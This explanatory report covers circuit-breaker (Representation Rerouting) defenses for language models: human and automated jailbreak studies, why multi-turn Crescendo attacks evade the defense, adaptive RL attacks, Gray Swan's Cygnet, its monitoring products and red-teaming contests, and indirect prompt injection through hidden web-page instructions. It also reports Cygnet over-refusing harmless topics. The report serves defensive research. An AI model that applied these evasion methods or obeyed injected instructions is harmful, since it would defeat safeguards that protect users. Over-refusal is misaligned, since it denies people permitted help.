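Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, ran the largest test of RR against human attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red teamers (people who try to break a model to find its weaknesses) a chat window and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The red teamers could talk to the model for as long as they liked and choose among three settings for how random its answers were. They could not see the model's internals, edit its replies or write the beginning of an answer.

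Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first attempt only partly succeeded, a second person started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A jailbreak counted only if the red teamer, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all classified the answer as harmful. The GPT-4o check removed about 12% of the RR jailbreaks that the human reviewers had accepted, so the reported rates are conservative.

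The team also ran six automated attacks and counted how often at least one of them worked. All the defended models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides RR, they included latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, and DeRTa, which teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The ASRs, in percent, were:

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human red teamers |
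|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |

Human red teamers broke RR on more than half of the requests, six times as often as the six automated attacks combined. Unlike the red teamers, two of those attacks had access to the model's weights. RR still held up much better than the other two defenses.

Successful attacks on RR took 13.9 minutes on average. Red teamers said the defense reacted to particular terms, so rewording often helped. They also said that once it had produced gibberish, the rest of the conversation was ruined. One complained that it "destroys all legitimate user requests surrounding the topic", which fits the OR-Bench result.

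Li, Han and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated rates, because the two kinds of attacker had different access and budgets. The study shows that RR often fails against skilled people, but it has no results for Llama-3 without a defense, so it doesn't show how much RR improved on the original model.

The same study tested RMU, RR's predecessor, on 43 biology questions. Human red teamers recovered the supposedly unlearned answers 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. GCG's failure on two prompts in the original RMU paper therefore poorly predicted what people could extract.

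### Why longer conversations get through

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, provided the missing baseline for one kind of attack by testing the original Llama-3 as well as the RR version. They used Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually approaches a harmful subject by building on the model's own replies. An automated version made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals and succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the RR version.

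The average combines very different results for individual goals. RR cut the success rate for Molotov cocktail instructions from 55.6% to 7.1%, but barely changed it for methamphetamine (23.5% to 23.1%). For converting a firearm to automatic fire, the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. With so few attempts per goal, only the largest of these differences are informative. The language model used to score the attempts also sometimes classified their success differently from the researchers.

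To find out why RR missed these attacks, the researchers carried out five successful ones by hand and examined the model's representations of the final, harmful answer. They trained a probe to distinguish tokens in RR's circuit breaker set from those in its retain set, and it classified 99.9% of held-out tokens correctly. They then kept the harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could see.

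When the context included only the last exchange, the probe usually classed many of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange sharply lowered that share in four of the five cases, and when the context included the whole conversation, the probe classed most of the tokens as benign. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the harmful share rose again, although the answer was identical.

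So RR's training does not always carry over from one attack to another. RR can break only representations that resemble those it trained on, and an innocent conversation can make the representations of a harmful answer too different. The context matters more than the number of turns, since pasting the entire conversation into a single message gave nearly the same result. To cover the harmful outputs, a developer would therefore have to cover the contexts in which they can appear, which is a much larger set.

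Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the probe may be responding to some other difference between RR's training data and these conversations. That would weaken the claim that the model represents the answer as benign, but RR's training data would still differ from the attacks it has to stop.

### An attacker that learns

Circuit breakers failed most completely in October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning. An attacking language model proposed a prompt, received the defended model's answer and a score, and tried again, while training made high-scoring prompts more likely. The attack had a 100% success rate on HarmBench and needed only the defended model's outputs, not its weights.

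Circuit breakers were not unusually weak among the twelve defenses. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most.

Nasr and colleagues place circuit breakers among defenses that train against existing attacks, and attribute their failure to the limits of learning from a fixed set of attacks. Zou and colleagues present RR as an alternative to that kind of training, and they are right that it differs, because the circuit breaker set contains harmful answers and no jailbreaks. Part of the criticism still applies, since RR learns from a fixed collection of harmful text and its training doesn't search for harmful states that the collection misses. Nasr and colleagues argue that only training which keeps generating new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and then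 only against the kinds of attack it used.

### The strongest attacker and the attacker's cost

Computer security usually judges a defense by whether the strongest plausible attacker can defeat it. Nasr and colleagues explicitly adopt this standard, assuming an attacker with ample computing power and saying they are not studying how hard any defense is to break. They do not consider a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can defeat it in a day, and RR fails this test.

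A defense can also be useful if it makes attacks take more time or resources. One reader of the Confirm Labs post argued that if GCG needed four times as many runs per success against RR, that would be a very strong result against GCG, even if the attack sometimes worked. By this standard, the evidence for RR is mixed and depends heavily on the attack.

The Crescendo results allow a rough estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the average is $1/p$. For the Molotov cocktail, RR raised this average about eightfold, from about 2 attempts to 14. For a phishing email, where the success rate fell from 83.3% to 75.0%, the average rose only from 1.2 to 1.3.

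RR can also add to other defenses. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-turn attacks in which a language model scores each reply to help the attacker improve the next prompt. Its defense rewords the replies to mislead that scoring without changing their meaning. Combining this defense with circuit breakers worked better than using either alone, so RR stopped some attacks that the rewording missed.

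How much the extra attempts matter depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model can limit the number of attempts and close accounts that keep triggering gibberish, so an attacker who needs 14 tries instead of 2 may be exposed. Someone who has downloaded one of the two open RR models can keep trying indefinitely, and usually wants only a few harmful answers, not all 240.

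## Cygnet and Gray Swan's business, 2024 to 2026

Gray Swan released the weights of the two RR models but not those of Cygnet, its own hardened model. Most attackers could therefore reach Cygnet only through a chat page or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

*Research-First AI Security* lists Gray Swan's co-founders as Matt Fredrikson, now its chief executive, and Zico Kolter, its chief scientist. Both came from Carnegie Mellon University and helped write the circuit-breaker paper. When Gray Swan (2024) announced its public launch on July 16, it said its leaders also included two founders of the Center for AI Safety, but did not name them.

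The launch came a month after the circuit-breaker preprint, and nine of the preprint's ten authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation. According to the footnotes, Zou and Fredrikson did the work while at the company, and Kolter did it as an adviser. The researchers were therefore evaluating a technique that their company was about to sell. But they published their code and two trained models, which allowed Confirm Labs and others to look for weaknesses almost at once.

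Gray Swan launched with two products. Shade is an automated tool that customers run repeatedly to test their AI systems against attacks, which the company keeps up to date. Cygnet was, in the company's words, "an illustration" of a language model tuned for safety. Anyone could chat with it for free, and developers could pay by the token to use it through the API. The launch announcement also invited companies to ask how Gray Swan could make their own models as resilient, so Cygnet served partly as an advertisement for that service.

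On its product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, Gray Swan offered to install the model on a customer's own machines and advertised a moderation service that checks text for misuse. The company claimed "unparalleled" security but acknowledged that no existing model can guarantee absolute safety.

### Cygnet's scores

In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues ran the same tests on Cygnet as on RR. Cygnet gave no harmful answers to plain requests or under eight of the nine attacks. The ninth, the input embedding attack, succeeded 7.9% of the time. Cygnet's average attack success rate was 0.8%, compared with 3.8% for RR and 38.1% for the original Llama-3. The researchers describe the improvement as roughly two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), but the averages give a factor of about 48.

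The researchers tested each attack with about 240 requests, so a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. The score also applies only to the attacks as the researchers ran them.

Cygnet also did better than the original model on tests of ability. All the scores except MT-Bench are percentages:

| Test | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
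| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.6 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| ARC-c (science questions) | 62.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 78.6 | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 51.7 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

RR is unlikely to explain these gains. Its retain loss is meant only to preserve existing ability, and the RR model's scores fell slightly on four of the six percentage tests. Zou and colleagues reveal only that Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods of representation control. Representation control includes LoRRA, which raised Llama 2's TruthfulQA scores in 2023, so a similar technique may be behind the 8-point gain on that test. Without the recipe or the weights, nobody outside the company can tell how much of Cygnet's robustness comes from RR.

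The robustness scores are also hard to interpret because the paper gives over-refusal rates for the RR models but not for Cygnet, so excessive refusal may explain some of the zeros. In addition, the embedding result came from an attack that Schwinn and Geisler later improved until it succeeded 100% of the time against RR. The improved attack needs a model's weights, so outsiders could not run it on Cygnet.

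### Outside tests

Scale AI's red teamers attacked Cygnet through the API between July 27 and August 7, 2024, with Gray Swan's permission. Li and colleagues used the same procedure as for the RR model. On the chat page, Cygnet's circuit breaker ended the conversation as soon as it triggered, but API users could continue, so the team based its main result on jailbreaks that came before the breaker triggered.

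By that count the red teamers succeeded on 169 of 240 requests, or 70.4%. They broke another 17 only after the breaker had triggered, and including those would bring the total to 77.5%. The rate for the open RR model was 51.7%, so people broke the commercial model more often than the open one, although the automated attacks had broken the open one more often.

The red teamers' comments suggest that one reason was that a single burst of gibberish from the RR model ruined the rest of the conversation, while Cygnet could still discuss a subject after refusing a request. The group of red teamers also changed during the study, and its members varied in skill, which may have contributed. Some still found Cygnet hard to break. Successful attacks on it took 16.5 minutes on average, compared with 13.9 for RR, and one participant likened the work to squeezing lemons until your hands cramp. Another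 complained that Cygnet refused to discuss simple, harmless things, which is some evidence of over-refusal, something the 2024 paper did not measure.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the 70.4% directly with the zeros in the circuit-breaker paper. They ran no automated attacks on Cygnet, and their system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) may have differed from the original. Even so, a customer who used the zeros to predict what skilled people could do in half an hour would have been badly wrong.

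*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested the open RR model and Cygnet with an automated attack that repeatedly tries each of 159 HarmBench requests. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 52% of requests against the RR model. The standard version of the attack, with up to 6,000 attempts, succeeded on only 5% against Cygnet. The researchers suggest that Gray Swan's extra defenses account for the lower rate.

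The researchers then adapted the setup to Cygnet, and the rate rose to 67%. A figure caption gives 86%, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy, but the text gives 67% in three places, so that is the safer number. With either number, the added defenses helped much more against the standard attack than against one adapted to them.

About 90% of the answers that the classifier marked as harmful included a notice that the model had been short-circuited. The breaker had triggered, but only after the model had written something harmful. Zou and colleagues had seen the same late triggering in one of the few examples they plotted for RR.

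How serious this is depends on what counts as a success. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even if the answer was incomplete, because small fragments can be misused, whereas Scale AI's reviewers required an answer to every part of the request. The 67% and the 70.4% therefore measure different things, and someone who needed complete instructions would have found Cygnet harder to exploit than one would expect from the 67%.

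### From a safer model to testing and monitoring

Gray Swan soon put much of its effort into finding weaknesses in other companies' models. In July 2024 it released nanoGCG, a free implementation of the GCG attack. In August it opened registration for a jailbreaking championship with $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, and in September it launched the Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models.

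Fredrikson described the first contest to Fortune for the article *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Contestants could jailbreak models from every developer. Some open models from Chinese laboratories took only minutes to jailbreak, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

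In spring 2025 Gray Swan ran a challenge with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in which participants attacked AI agents. Google DeepMind and Anthropic sponsored it and helped raise the prize pool to $170,000, and the US government's AI Safety Institute co-judged. Gray Swan called it the largest public evaluation of agent safety to date. Other contests that spring covered harmful content in a model's reasoning and attacks through images.

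Gray Swan's other products also draw on the contests. Its *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack* advertises a database drawn from more than 1.8 million attack attempts in the Arena. Shade uses the database to test a customer's exact combination of model, prompts, data and software tools. Customers can hire some of the best contestants for private testing.

The company's product for blocking attacks is now Cygnal, which monitors AI systems while they run. According to Gray Swan's *How Cygnal Works*, a customer sends Cygnal messages and a policy to check them against, and Cygnal returns a violation score. In an earlier Gray Swan guide, *Monitor Requests*, the score runs from 0 for no violation to 1 for a clear one.

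This defense differs from RR because a service that receives only messages cannot read or change the representations of the model that wrote them. It resembles the moderation service that Gray Swan had offered with Cygnet. In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues had criticized such filters on a model's input and output as "cumbersome, resource-intensive" and often vulnerable to attack.

The change makes commercial sense because companies that rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic do not have its weights. They cannot add circuit breakers to it, but they can send conversations to a monitor. They can also write their own policies, such as a ban on giving financial advice, and change them without retraining anything. Gray Swan's public descriptions of Cygnal focus on these policies and do not mention circuit breaking, so it is unclear whether Cygnal's classifier uses a related technique.

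Cygnet gradually disappeared from Gray Swan's marketing. In June 2025, *Cygnet v1.0.0* presented the original 8-billion-parameter model, and the company promised to apply the approach to new ones. The main product page was still online that September. By May 2026 the company described its platform as Cygnal, Shade and the Arena, and in November its *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* listed the same three. Cygnet is evidently no longer a main product, though customers may still be able to get it on request.

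### Investors, customers and the new Arena

On May 28, 2026, Gray Swan announced that it had raised $40 million in a Series A, usually a young company's first large round of investment. Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led the round, with other investors including Snowflake Ventures, Samsung Next and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. In the announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) wrote that the company had more than 20 customers, including AI developers and other large companies. The data company Snowflake had built Gray Swan's monitoring into its platform.

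The announcement emphasized Gray Swan's standing with leading developers. Eleven recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cited the company, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These citations are for its work as an evaluator, so they show that leading developers value its tests but are not evidence that any of them trains its models with circuit breakers.

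The company's figures for Arena participation vary. The funding announcement reported more than 15,000 participants, while the company's leadership page claims over 23,000. Fredrikson told Fortune that the community had grown to about 15,000, measured by membership of its online chat group, and that keeping those people engaged had taken a lot of work.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that an agent will read. Fredrikson said that developers had made their models substantially more robust since 2024, and that attacking agents took more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people were able and willing to attempt it. The new site therefore includes beginner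 challenges and training certificates.

The company also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. Participants in those contests are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements. In all its tests, Gray Swan monitors the agents for signs that they are breaking out of the simulated environment.

RR is poorly suited to stopping indirect prompt injection. For example, hidden text on a web page might tell an agent to email a user's files to a stranger. The harm comes from who gave the instruction, since the agent's command may be identical to one the user could have given for a good reason. RR trains against outputs a model should never produce, so it has no clear way to tell the two cases apart. It did reduce compliance in the 2024 agent tests, but the requests in those tests were harmful in themselves.

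### Use by other developers

In February 2025, xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, published a draft framework for managing the risks of its future systems. The draft listed three examples of safeguards that xAI "may potentially utilize": refusal training, input and output filters, and circuit breakers, with a reference to the paper by Zou and colleagues. xAI did not report in the draft that any version of Grok used circuit breakers.

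Six months later, the framework that xAI (2025) published in August no longer listed circuit breakers. Its safeguards were safety training, system prompts and filters. For biological and chemical weapons, it described AI-powered filters that monitor conversations for specific topics and return a brief refusal. It kept the WMDP benchmark, which came from the same line of research as circuit breakers, as a test of hazardous knowledge. The xAI (2026) framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, listed the same three kinds of safeguard.

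xAI did not explain the omission. It may have tried circuit breakers and rejected them, or never tried them at all. Both later frameworks also mention "a broad variety of techniques", so the company could be using the method without listing it. Nor do xAI's choices reveal what other developers do, since companies can keep the details of their safeguards private.

Zou has continued to promote the idea as a research direction. In an October 2025 lecture, he listed "generalized circuit breaking" as a priority.
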